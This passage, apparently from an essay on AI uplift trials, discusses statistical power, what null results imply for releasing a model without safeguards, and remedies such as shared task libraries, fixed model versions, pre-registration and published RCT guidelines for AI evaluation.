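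| Trial's chance of detecting dangerous uplift | Probability of dangerous uplift after a null result |
|---|---|
| 36% | 14% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1.3% |

Only the last trial would justify releasing the model without the safeguards. The first row uses Active Site's power to detect an odds ratio of 2. Active Site's actual counts are slightly more reassuring than a non-significant result alone, and would lower the probability to about 9%, still well above 2%. The starting probability and the harm assigned to each kind of error are invented, and people will disagree about both. But if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, a null result from a weak trial should rarely change the decision.

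### Which remedies would help

Many researchers want uplift trials to be more alike. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that organisations develop a shared library of tasks, and that trials in common settings use standard control conditions. Both would make it more reasonable to average results across trials. The library would also save each team from designing and piloting its own tasks.

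But a flaw in a shared task can affect every trial that uses it. If the standard task is too hard for almost everyone, every trial will miss the same effects, and averaging the results won't reveal the problem. A standard control without AI will also become less realistic each year. A good compromise would be for each trial to include a common task and control for comparison with other trials, and to add whatever else is needed for the decision it is meant to inform. Comparable designs help only if the estimates are reasonably precise. School trials have used standardised tests for years, but their results are still too imprecise to rank.

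A developer could promise researchers an unchanged copy of a model for the length of a trial, labelled with its exact version and settings. Everyone would then know what the trial had tested, and another team could repeat it. However, an attacker might be using a newer model by the time the trial ends. Researchers should still fix the version, because they can reason about how a newer model differs from a known one but not from an unknown mixture of versions.

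Registering the analysis in advance takes little effort and would stop a team from choosing among results like the three risk ratios at Los Alamos, but it doesn't make an estimate more precise. If some results stayed secret, a public register of all uplift trials would at least let outsiders know how many were missing. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal for tiered access, in which approved readers see details that would be unsafe to publish.

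*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes many of these ideas in its 33 guidelines. Researchers should name one primary outcome and decide in advance what size of effect would matter. They should report results in both original and standardised units, with confidence intervals, and publish the averages, standard deviations and group sizes that a later meta-analysis would need. Publishing these figures is especially valuable because many such details are missing from older education studies.

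One guideline sets the significance threshold for new claims about the effects of AI at 0.005 instead of 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. That makes sense for a claim that AI improves productivity, but it is a poor fit for misuse trials. The stricter threshold makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect, which is the more dangerous mistake when safety is at stake. Active Site's chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 would have fallen from 36% to roughly 10%. The guidelines also advise planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4, which at this threshold takes about 170 to 300 people in each group. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 people in total. The guidelines' advice to consider equivalence testing when the expected effect is small or zero suits safety decisions much better.

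The guidelines also take a lot of resources to follow in full, and nobody has yet tested whether they improve research. The full list could discourage small teams from running useful pilots. Funders could start by requiring the easiest items, such as registration, exact model versions and complete results for every group.

None of these measures replaces a larger sample. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that several organisations could jointly run one or more large laboratory trials to find out where AI helps or misleads people, then turn the findings into tests that developers can run on each new model. This is probably the best use of a large trial's budget, because the results would remain useful after the original models were obsolete. Researchers would still need to check the tests against further human trials, because a test built around the mistakes of 2025 chatbots might not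 predict how much a later agent helps.
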